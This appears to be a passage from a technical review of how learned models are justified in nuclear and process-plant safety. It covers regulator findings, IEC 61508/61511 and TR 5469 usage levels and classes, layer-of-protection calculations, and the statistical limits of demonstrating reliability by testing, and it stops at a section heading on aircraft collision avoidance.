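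One common design uses the other sensors' readings to predict what each sensor should read. For example, a model might use a pump's speed and flow and the room temperature to predict that a bearing should be at 71 °C. If the alarm is set for differences above 5 °C, a reading of 78 °C triggers an anomaly alarm. The developer can train the model on records of normal operation, so they don't need examples of every fault.

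OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says the participants concluded that explainability is essential for supporting a safety case but not sufficient where the safety stakes are high. They wanted AI systems to give reasons that people can quantify and audit, and defence in depth to remain the foundation.

The bearing example illustrates why an explanation is not enough. A complete and correct account of the model's calculation can show that it raised the alarm because the measured temperature was 7 °C higher than the other readings implied, but not whether the bearing is overheating or the sensor has drifted. Stopping the pump may prevent damage if the bearing is overheating, but if the sensor is wrong, it gains nothing and may disturb the plant. To find out which is true, an operator could compare a second sensor or check the bearing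 for vibration, and both checks draw on knowledge of how the pump works.

A model that only flags a reading as unusual is detecting. If it recommends stopping a pump, it is advising, and if it stops the pump itself, it is acting. The same score on the same test data would support using the model to detect much better than using it to advise or act.

Explanations also don't prevent false alarms. A system that checks 1,000 sensors every minute makes 1.44 million checks a day. Even if only one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, operators get about 14 a day. Adelard warns that people may come to ignore such a system's alarms, including genuine ones.

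RegLab's other main finding was that participants wanted evidence that the data are high-quality, well managed and representative, not merely plentiful. "Representative" is hard to define for an anomaly detector, because data from normal operation represent the conditions the model will usually meet, but its value for safety depends on detecting rare faults. The participants recommended working groups to develop guidance on verification and on the practical limits of AI in nuclear plants.

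### Comparing the plant with and without the model

Nuclear regulators do not explicitly require a causal account of why a learned model works, but the requirement to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) does call for a causal comparison. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to compare an AI system with the alternatives and to consider how it changes risk over its lifetime. To do this, operators have to estimate what would happen with and without the model.

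Adelard's three proposed justifications depend on this comparison to different degrees. An operator can argue that the plant tolerates any failure of the model, that other equipment or people prevent the harm, or that the model removes larger risks than it introduces. The last argument requires a good estimate of the model's effect.

Test accuracy does not supply that estimate. A weld model might find 92% of defects when radiographers find 90%, and the plant could still miss more defects because radiographers examine images less carefully once a model has sorted them. Engineers could measure this effect without putting a plant at risk. They could randomly assign radiographers to examine images with known defects, either with or without the model, and count the defects each group misses.

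ONR acknowledges that real-world data for such comparisons are often lacking. It suggests gathering them in trials or early operation, starting with strict controls and removing those that experience shows are unnecessary. This works well for waste sorting because staff learn how often the model misses an item while they still check every one, and removing the checks does not change the model's inputs.

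A trial of the turbine adviser on the old maintenance schedule would have the same limit as shadow operation of the corrosion model. To learn what happens with less maintenance, the plant would have to reduce it, starting with a few parts whose failure would not stop the turbine.

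## What do the process industries' functional safety standards allow?

A chemical plant has several layers of protection against the same accident, and its designers claim a numerical reduction in risk for most of them. If they claim part of that reduction for an ML component, the component comes under the functional safety standards, which cover protection by electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. The committees that wrote the current standards barely considered ML components and have not finished their replacements.

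### Four layers around a tank

Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes a tank that separates gas from liquid. An ordinary control system keeps conditions steady by adjusting valves. If it closes the outlet valve by mistake, pressure builds up and the tank could explode. An alarm can prompt an operator to step in. If that fails, a safety instrumented function closes the inlet. It has its own sensor, logic unit and shutdown valve, like the pressure trip in the earlier fault tree. If that also fails, a mechanical relief valve releases the gas to a flare.

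The relief valve has no safety integrity level (SIL), because the functional safety standards do not cover purely mechanical equipment. It also has the simplest causal justification in the plant, since the pressure itself pushes the valve open.

Engineers use a layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to check whether the layers are sufficient. For each event that could start the accident, they multiply its yearly frequency by each layer's probability of failure, then add the results. The figures below are illustrative but follow Lundteigen's rules. The target is at most one overpressure in 10,000 years.

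| Starting event | Per year | Control system fails | Alarm and operator fail | Trip fails | Relief valve fails | Overpressures per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control system closes the outlet | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| Someone closes a valve downstream | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.000005 |

The control system gets no credit in the first row because it caused the problem. In the other rows, it can be credited with a failure probability of 0.1 at best, because designers may not claim that ordinary control equipment is more reliable than the weakest SIL 1 function. The trip's failure probability of 0.01 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so a cautious designer would specify SIL 2.

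The total is 0.000055 a year, or one overpressure in about 18,000 years. Without the alarm it would be one in 1,800 years, so the plant needs the alarm to meet its target.

### Adding an alarm adviser

Suppose the company replaces the alarm with an ML adviser that reads many sensors, predicts dangerous pressure rises and tells the operator what to do. It misses 1% of dangerous rises in tests, so the company wants to use 0.01 for this layer instead of 0.1.

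| Alarm layer | Probability that the layer fails | One overpressure in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent alarm, no adviser | 0.1 | 18,000 years |
| Adviser, as the company claims | 0.01 | 180,000 years |
| Adviser, counting the operator's mistakes | 0.109 | 17,000 years |
| Adviser that relies on the control system | 1 (no credit) | 1,800 years |
| Independent alarm, but an adviser hides 20% of genuine alarms | 0.28 | 6,500 years |

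The company's claim leaves out the operator, who still fails to take the right action one time in ten. The layer works only if the adviser works and the operator takes the right action, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109. Even a perfect model would only reduce this to 0.1.

Independence matters even more. If the adviser gets its readings from the control system, the fault that closes the outlet valve may also leave the adviser without usable readings. The analyst therefore can't credit the adviser in the first row, or in the second, where the control system has already been credited.

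In the last case, the company keeps the independent alarm and claims no risk reduction from the adviser, which only reduces the operator's workload by hiding alarms it classifies as unimportant. The plant still misses its target if the adviser hides more than about 9% of the genuine alarms. The 1% measured in the tests may not hold in service either, if the test records come from pressure rises that operators were already bringing under control.

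### What the two standards ask of a safety function

Manufacturers of sensors and controllers develop their products under IEC 61508. Companies that build process plants, mostly from already certified devices, follow IEC 61511. A safety integrity level (SIL) sets requirements for redundancy, a low enough calculated probability of failure, and working methods that keep design mistakes rare.

None of this guarantees that the function does the right thing. Lundteigen warns that "a perfectly reliable device, not fit for the purpose, will not be safe", and gives the example of level sensors that use the wrong measuring principle for the tank. Similarly, an ML component could run without hardware faults and still predict the wrong quantity.

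IEC 61511 requires engineers to write a safety requirements specification before they design a safety function in detail. They must state the expected causes of a demand, the safe state of the process, the response time, and the functional relationship between inputs and outputs, including any mathematical functions. For a fixed-limit trip, that relationship takes one line. For a neural network, a company could print all the weights, but a reviewer could not tell from them whether the valve would close when it should. The specification therefore requires engineers to know what causes the danger and to give a readable rule for the response, but not to prove separately that the rule is causally right.

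The standards give some weight to a good operating record. IEC 61508 lets a company use hardware with less redundancy if it has extensive data on failures in the field. Lundteigen reports that Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices running continuously would take 3.4 years to reach that total. Upgrades to the hardware or software can invalidate the data. If each retraining did so, a model retrained every year could never reach the total on a thousand devices. The rule also concerns hardware failures, and software has its own requirements.

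### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. Its tables give each technique a grade at each SIL. The most negative grade is "not recommended". Lundteigen explains that this is strong advice against a technique, and that a developer who uses the technique anyway should justify the choice.

The 2010 edition's table on software architecture has a row for "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The row reportedly has no recommendation at SIL 1 and "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, published in January 2024, includes the row in its review of which techniques in the tables suit AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

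The row's wording is narrower than advice against AI in general, although it is often read that way. The neighbouring rows cover ways to recover from faults, such as retrying an operation or continuing with reduced functions. This suggests that the committee meant programs that use AI to correct faults while running, not a trained model that detects high pressure.

Lundteigen nevertheless writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. That is stronger than a grade of "not recommended", but her reasons do not depend on the row. The standard calls for software with a correct specification, no built-in design faults, a simple and understandable structure, and predictable behaviour. A trained network falls short on these points for much the same reasons as under DO-178C. These are good reasons to doubt that a large neural network can comply, but they apply much less to a regression formula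 with five coefficients, which an engineer can read and check.

### Usage levels and classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 makes the same distinction. The report is informative, so it sets no requirements, but it gives engineers a way to sort uses of AI, first by where the AI is used. The plant examples in the table are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to close the inlet valve |
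| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A network diagnoses a sticking shutdown valve |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool writes the trip's logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An optimiser changes how often the trip has to act |
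| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A separate computer estimates product quality |

Level C includes AI that provides extra risk reduction, as long as the risk stays acceptable if the AI fails. The alarm adviser therefore fits Level C if the LOPA shows that the plant meets its target without it. In the example above, the plant needs the alarm layer, so an adviser that replaces the alarm belongs in Level A, even though an operator makes the final decision.

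The second question is how far existing standards can deal with the technology:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** existing standards do not work, and nobody knows a sufficient set of additional methods.

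Parts of the same component can belong to different classes. The program that does a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. At Level D, existing methods are enough for all three classes, because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

The introduction to TR 5469 comes closer to requiring causal justification than the aviation objectives do. It says that developers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety requirements where a "known and understood scientific relationship" connects the quantities that determine the function's behaviour, and that this is hard to show where no scientific model exists. The report also mentions phenomena that people cannot observe without influencing the data.

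It also describes how a learned model can move into Class I. Engineers can extract a relationship from the trained model, validate it as engineering knowledge, and then use it in a conventional design. Suppose a network warns of a runaway reaction whenever the temperature rises while the coolant flow falls. Engineers could check this relationship against the reactor's heat balance and then program it as an ordinary rule, justified by the heat balance rather than by the learned model.

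However, a Class II model does not need a scientific explanation if other methods reduce the risk enough. The report's basic diagram of an AI system also omits feedback loops, although a note in the report says they apply when AI is closely tied to decisions or changes the real-world situation. These are the cases where a model's advice can make its old data misleading.

### What Class II models have to show

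For a model that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 suggests looking at three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. Developers choose the properties they need at each stage, find methods to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the results. They then combine these criteria in an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for example because it is as low as reasonably practicable.

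A worked example in the report concerns a network that helps a vehicle interpret camera images. The desired properties include:

- specifiability, for example whether anyone can specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image
- interpretability
- generalisation to new inputs within the intended range
- ability to deal with conditions that differ from training
- robustness to small disturbances
- diversity, if the design relies on several networks
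- a meaningful level of confidence

The methods can be ordinary. For example, to check the labels, two people independently mark the road lanes in every image, and a third marks a random 10%.

The report also links test data to the hazard analysis. For example, if a plant's analysis finds that a blocked outlet, a runaway reaction and an external fire can each cause overpressure, the test data should include all three, with enough examples of the reasonable variations of each, such as a full and a half-full tank. The model's answers should also stay stable across variations that a person would treat as the same situation.

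A team that followed this advice might notice that its records contain no severe excursions in which no operator stepped in, but only if someone had listed "no operator steps in" as a variation. TR 5469 suggests checking whether the data are biased towards particular situations, but it doesn't explain how to work out what would have happened if a different action had been taken.

Adding training data to fix one problem can also cause another. Extra examples of runaway reactions may change how a learned model responds to a blocked outlet, so the developer has to test its response to both hazards again. In ordinary software, engineers can usually test the protection against each hazard separately.

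A second example in the report is a warehouse robot whose cameras feed a network that estimates distances. A conventional program uses these estimates to stop the robot if something is too close. The network makes automatic safety decisions possible, so it is at Level A1. A network that recommends a treatment for a runaway reaction would have the same usage level but would need much more evidence about the treatment's effects. Like the nuclear regulators' four regions, the usage levels do not measure how much causal support a model needs.

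For Class III, TR 5469 identifies no adequate set of properties and methods at any level from A1 to C. The practical choices are to use another technology, wait for better methods, or redesign the plant so that the model cannot affect safety.

### Conventional back-up and supervision

According to TR 5469, designing a system that tolerates the AI's failures is better than only improving the AI. One design has a conventional back-up, such as a simpler controller or a shutdown, and a monitor that switches to it when the model's inputs or outputs look wrong. The monitor has to allow for the time the process takes to respond, so waiting until outputs are already unsafe would be too late. If a reactor heats up by 2°C a minute, emergency cooling takes five minutes to work and the limit is 110°C, the monitor must switch by 100°C.

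Another design keeps the model's output within conventional limits, as the nuclear regulators also suggest. This is less useful if the limits are too tight. For example, a model that can only set the feed rate to between 98% and 100% of an ordinary controller's value can add little to that controller.

Developers can also combine the outputs of several models by voting. Models trained on the same records may make the same mistakes, so the report recommends diversity in the data, labelling rules, development teams and sensors. A human supervisor is another option, but people can make things worse. In the report's example, a self-driving vehicle slows down because of black ice, and a driver who hasn't noticed the ice takes over.

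Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) build on this arrangement in *AI and Functional safety*. They separate the component that monitors the model from the supervisor who can override it, and they want the supervisor to be a person. They also add a component that retrains and retests the model when its performance declines. The back-up in their designs does little more than bring the process to a safe state.

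In a plant, these designs often keep the ordinary trip and add the model as an earlier, more sophisticated response. Analysts can then credit the trip with the risk reduction in the LOPA. The plant's safety does not depend on the model, though the model may prevent some shutdowns.

### TS 22440 and the new IEC 61508

The next edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes. It clarifies how AI fits into its scope but mostly refers readers to outside guidance for details. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's record for that part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). IEC registered the final text of Part 3, on software, on 1 June.

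In a draft of Part 1 published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies directly to Class I software, and to Class II software together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to a note, companies can apply the concept of a SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class, even Class III. The row on fault correction in the 2010 edition has been under review for the new edition. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 has an annex called "Data Driven Systems", but its headings concern systems that engineers configure with parameters, not models that learn.

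TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is a technical specification and contains requirements, whereas the earlier report only offered information. ISO/IEC's comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. National standards bodies can still ask for changes to a committee draft. If IEC publishes the new IEC 61508 before the TS 22440 series is complete, developers of Class II models will have to refer to an incomplete series.

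Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to treat TR 5469 and TS 22440 as required in practice. They also see TS 22440 as a step towards a European standard that companies could use to show compliance with EU law.

### Learned models in today's plants

The familiar uses of data-driven models in process plants are outside the safety functions. A soft sensor uses temperatures and pressures to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure continuously, such as product purity. Advanced control uses a model of the plant to adjust several valves together. Engineers often fit that model to tests in which they move one valve at a time, so it has experimental evidence of cause and effect within the tested range.

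Like the turbine adviser in the nuclear example, these models can still affect safety by making the protection act more often. For example, an optimiser might run the tank closer to its pressure limit to increase production, so that the control system causes one dangerous pressure rise a year instead of one every two years. The total in the LOPA above would then rise to 0.000105 overpressures a year, or one in 9,500 years, and the plant would miss its target.

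Myklebust and colleagues propose using AI to assist safety work by retrieving information from past hazard analyses, putting safety requirements into machine-readable form, or helping classify equipment failures. Classifying failures needs more care than it may seem to, because plants use recorded dangerous failures to decide how often to test their safety equipment. If the AI mislabelled half of these failures as harmless, the estimated failure rate would halve. The plant could then double the time between tests and still calculate the same probability of failure on demand, although the true probability would roughly double.

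The same experts foresee AI inside a safety instrumented function only "in rare cases". Existing standards do not cover the extra work this would need, such as analysing the risks that the AI introduces, watching for changes in its data and deciding when to retrain it.

In Britain, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, has published guidance from a working group that included former inspectors from HSE and the nuclear regulator. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) says that AI methods differ greatly from those in conventional safety standards, so companies need alternative safety arguments. Where no accepted standard exists, a company can argue from first principles, but the guidance recommends caution where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. The guidance is not HSE policy, but it is consistent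 with HSE's practice of accepting equivalents to IEC 61511. A company could therefore propose a learned trip, but would have to justify it largely without a standard.

Myklebust and colleagues name no trained model that has its own SIL. One may exist, since companies do not have to publish all their safety assessments. Buyers should check whether a certificate covers the model itself or only the software or hardware used to run it. For example, TR 5469 notes that TensorRT, a program that converts trained models into a form that can run in a product, is certified. A certified program or a SIL-rated chip can reliably run a model that gives wrong answers.

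## How much safety can testing on data demonstrate?

Developers can directly estimate how often a learned model gives wrong answers by testing it many times and counting its failures. This works for modest reliability claims, but showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

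(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The table applies this rule to the highest failure rate that each level allows.

| Level | Limit per demand | Clean demands needed | Limit per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
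| Catastrophic failure in aviation | – | – | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion (340,000 years) |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a SIL 3 claim would need about 4,700 demands. Hours from a whole fleet can be added together, but 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would still need 340 years to support the aviation figure, and the manufacturer could not change the model during that time.

Even the smaller numbers of demands can take too long to collect in real operation. The pressure trip in the first fault tree faced a surge once in ten years, so 300 surges would take 3,000 years. Testers therefore have to create demands on a rig or in a simulator and show that these resemble real ones.

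### Two arguments from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years, on average, to see one failure.

Failures become rarer as developers fix faults, but extrapolating from this trend doesn't make it practical to test a program until it reaches the target. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs a second, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault. Combining several separately written programs doesn't help either, because someone would have to show how rarely the programs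 fail together.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 months. They thought this was of little use for flight control, but it could help in testing a model trained to copy a known algorithm. If the cruise-level network gave one recommendation per flight hour, a thousand computers, each checking one recommendation per second, could check 3 billion in about five weeks.

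The reference algorithm and the test program would then have to be at least as reliable as the claim. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, had concluded that even testing combined with other evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice, often fell short by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the reference answers mattered more. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the earlier Sizewell B.

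Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the reliability testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. They were replying to writers who had attributed to them a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They also rejected the argument that aviation can do without quantitative evidence because testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If society accepts a system whose reliability has not been demonstrated, they argued, it should do so openly, as a decision about acceptable risk.

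### Adding what assessors already know

The 3/n rule uses only the test results, but an assessor may also know how similar components have performed. Bayesian inference combines such prior knowledge with the test results. It normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that leaves the least confidence after the tests.

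Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the general formula. Suppose the claim is a failure probability of at most 0.001, the limit for SIL 3. In the worst case, the assessor's 90% belongs to a failure probability of exactly 0.0001 and the other 10% to one just above 0.001. After n clean tests, confidence in the claim is at least

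0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 830 tests, compared with 3,000 under the 3/n rule. The 95% here is a degree of belief, so it doesn't mean the same thing as the 95% in the 3/n rule. Much of the reduction in tests comes from what the assessor believed beforehand.

| Prior confidence that the probability is at most 0.0001 | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
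| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |

An assessor who was already 90% confident of a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would still need 830 million failure-free hours, or about 95,000 years, to demonstrate a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. CBI answers the objection that testing ignores other evidence well, but it does not make the aviation limit practical to demonstrate by testing.

Littlewood and Strigini point to good engineering practice as another kind of prior evidence, because it can support the belief that a program has no faults and would therefore never fail. That belief is plausible for a few lines of code but not for most learned models. Salako and Muhammad assume that the classifier they assess is imperfect.

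They also show how much can depend on a single failure, using the example of a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake. Suppose the assessor has set a minimum for the monitor's total error rate but not for missed dangers, and the monitor misses one danger. The worst case then includes the belief that a good monitor never misses a danger. One miss refutes this, so confidence falls to zero and no number of later successes restores it. If the records show only that some failure occurred, without its type, a finite number of successes is enough to restore confidence. Less detailed records can therefore support a more optimistic conclusion. Setting a minimum for each type of error keeps confidence from falling to zero, but the assessor needs evidence for those minimums.

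Tests may also be less independent than they look. If 3,000 test images come from 30 video clips, with 100 nearly identical frames in each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests. The bound would then be about 0.1 instead of 0.001. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found, for a nuclear protection system, that assuming independence can make Bayesian assessments extremely optimistic. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), when prior evidence is weak, a long run without failures can even reduce confidence, because it could come from tests that repeat one another as well as from reliable software.

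### Tests have to resemble use

All these calculations assume that the test cases come from the conditions of use, in the same proportions. Suppose a learned trip passes 10,000 tests, which gives an upper bound of 0.0003 and seems comfortably within SIL 3. The tests all involve blocked outlets or runaway reactions, on which the model's true failure rate is 0.0001. In service, one demand in 500 comes from a fire outside the vessel, and the model misses half of these. Its real failure rate is

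0.998 × 0.0001 + 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.0011

The trip therefore misses SIL 3. Fires account for only 0.2% of the demands but about 91% of the failures. More tests of the original two kinds would measure the 0.0001 more precisely but would never reveal the failures during fires.

A random sample of 10,000 real demands would have included about 20 fires, and the model would have failed on about 10 of them. Random sampling therefore protects against rare conditions that nobody has thought of, but few plants have thousands of real demands to sample from. Engineers who already know that fires can cause a demand need far fewer tests, because they can simulate 300 fires. If the model passed all 300, the tests would limit its failure rate in fires to 0.01, and fires would then add at most 0.00002 to the total failure rate.

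The proportions can also change later, which is one form of distribution shift. If fires rose to 1% of demands, the failure rate would rise to 0.0051. Engineers can calculate this if they know the failure rate for each condition. According to *CUBICS*, Bayesian assessments of perception systems now let the failure rate depend on the environment in this way. But engineers have no rate for a new condition. The rate within a condition can also change when people act on a model's output, as when the release rate for severe excursions rose from 1.1% to 20%.

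*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses CBI to carry some evidence over to new conditions. In its example, a self-driving car has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. Adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. On that assumption, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the car completes more winter scenarios.

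This is more sensible than reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. But the 90% depends on a judgement about which situations are adverse. If the car's main weakness were children playing in the street, and nobody had listed that as adverse, summer could be worse despite the lower percentage.

### Counting a mitigation's successes

As with the overheating batches, people often cannot tell afterwards whether a mitigation was needed. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem for the braking monitor, because someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Researchers have done this by replaying simulated drives with and without the monitor, or by modelling how a real car and the other road users would have moved. The answer then depends on the traffic model, and Salako and Muhammad leave that uncertainty out of their calculations.

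The same difficulty affects n in the 3/n rule. Suppose a learned trip has shut down a process 3,000 times and no vessel has burst. If every shutdown was necessary, the operator can claim a failure probability below 0.001. If the pressure would have fallen by itself in 2,700 cases, there were only 300 demands, and the bound is 0.01. The plant's records look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an engineer has to work out whether the pressure would have fallen without the shutdown, which requires causal knowledge of the process.

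### Why generalisation bounds are loose

Test data can run short, so theorists have also derived bounds from the training data. For a model that someone chose in advance, the chance that its error rate on n random records is more than t below its true rate is at most e^(−2nt²). But training picks one model out of many because it fits those records, and one of the many may fit well by luck. If there are M possible models, the chance that luck misleads the developer about any of them is at most M times as large. Setting this to δ gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

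true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose the corrosion developer trains on 16,000 records and wants 95% confidence. A formula with five coefficients, each stored in 16 bits, has 80 bits and therefore 2⁸⁰ possible versions. The second term is 0.043, so the true error is at most 4.3 percentage points above the training error. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 8 million bits, and the second term is about 13. This bound is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The developer would need about 28 billion records to reduce the network's second term to 0.01.

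The bound is loose because it covers every network that training could have produced, including ones that memorise the data. If the developer could compress the trained network to 2,000 bits without changing its answers, the term would fall to 0.21, which is still far too large for most safety claims. The simpler bound from 4,000 independent test records is 1.9 percentage points for a network of any size. All these bounds assume that future cases come from the same source as the data.

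### Putting the numbers into an assurance case

Developers combine this kind of evidence in an assurance case, which is like a safety case but can also cover properties other than safety. One widely cited method for machine learning in autonomous systems is AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022), developers using AMLAS need evidence that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and that the model meets its requirements in tests. They have to justify and document any shortfall in the data. AMLAS does not provide a way to calculate how a shortfall changes the failure rate, so reviewers have to judge how much it matters.

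Kläs and colleagues propose a calculation to fill this gap. In their example, a network may miss at most 2 in 1,000 stop signs without giving a warning, and they want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. With perfect data, it could miss no more than 148 signs in 100,000 test images to pass. They then adjust the failure rate that the tests have to rule out.

| Cumulative adjustment | Upper bound that the tests must show |
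|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.0020 |
| 1 in 2,000 uses is outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 |
| The component detects at least 30% of its own failures | 0.0021 |
| Satellite positioning detects about half of the uses outside those conditions | 0.0025 |
| 1 in 1,000 test labels is wrong | 0.0015 |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show that wrong labels limit what testing can demonstrate, which the 3/n rule does not take into account. Kläs and colleagues cautiously assume that every wrong label could conceal a failure, so one wrong label in 1,000 uses up half of the original allowance. The same error rate would use up the whole allowance for SIL 3, however many images the developer tested. They also found no reasonable way to measure how well advanced detectors recognise unfamiliar conditions, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended range. The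 figure of 1 in 2,000 itself comes partly from expert judgement.

Dong and colleagues calculate the failure rate by dividing the input space into many regions, each small enough that all inputs in it should have the same correct answer. For each region, they estimate how often real inputs fall in it, test the model on random points inside it, and multiply that frequency by the share of points the model gets wrong. They then add the products to get the overall failure rate, as in the calculation with fires.

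Dong and colleagues first tried this on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 regions. The model got 1.8% of the test points wrong, but the method estimated a failure rate of 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490%. They attribute the difference to the model's robustness. The estimate may also be lower because the method treats the model's most common answer as correct in any region without data, so a model that was consistently wrong there would appear to make no errors. The narrow margin between the estimate and its upper bound reflects sampling error and does not allow for a mistake in this assumption.

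Images have too many possible regions to test, so the method compresses them and samples areas around the existing images. It assumes that the data represent actual use. Dong and colleagues admit this may not be true, because developers often collect equal numbers of each category. The method revealed useful differences between models. Training an underwater robot's network to resist small disturbances lowered its estimated failure rate. The same kind of training cut a ground robot's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that such a loss can make a model less reliable overall.

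*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal. A regulator would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances a model must withstand. The developer would then measure the model against that limit, without having to reveal its weights. Separating these steps is a good idea because society, not the developer, should decide how much risk is acceptable.

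The measurement itself is much less convincing. The developer slightly disturbs an image many times and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal curve, the curve's tail gives the chance of an error. Suppose 1,000 scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an error requires a score of 0.50. That is six standard deviations above the average, so the estimated chance of an error is about one in a billion. But no score was close to 0.50, so this estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If a rare smear pattern caused an error once in 10,000 disturbances, 1,000 samples would miss it about 90% of the time.

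Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method could certify an unsafe model if sampling missed such a weakness. They report that its estimates were within 1% of exact results on small networks, but that is weak support for a claim of one in a billion. The method also starts from images the model classifies correctly, so it does not count pedestrians the model misses outright.

Their example is an emergency braking system with a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they report no measured rate. They propose to combine the results for many images using Hoeffding's inequality, the source of the e^(−2nt²) term above. Reaching a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. The certificate would also no longer hold if conditions moved outside the agreed range.

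### When test results are enough

Test results alone could be enough for a detector with a modest target, such as the weld model or a network that reads a pressure gauge for a SIL 2 trip, if the developer has a representative sample of cases.

For claims much stricter than SIL 3, there are usually too few tests to demonstrate the claim, so it needs other support as well. That support does not have to be causal. It could be a proof about the network's behaviour or an independent trip. For conditions missing from the data, someone has to argue either that they are rare enough or that the model will handle them, and both arguments require knowledge of what affects the model and the process.

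When a model's advice changes what people do, more records of their old behaviour cannot show what will happen next. The two control models that fitted the same data perfectly are an example of this problem. Engineers need to know the mechanism or run an experiment, and the 3/n rule applies to the experiment too. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 unattended severe excursions ends in a release, a plant would have to leave 3,000 of them unattended without a release. At the true rate of 20%, it could expect the first release at about the fifth excursion.

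## Can proofs and independent safeguards stand in for an explanation?

For some networks, engineers can replace testing on sampled inputs with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. For others, they can add a safeguard that takes over when the network goes wrong. Researchers have tried both on aircraft collision avoidance, where a bad output could turn one aircraft towards another.

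### From a table of advice to 45 networks

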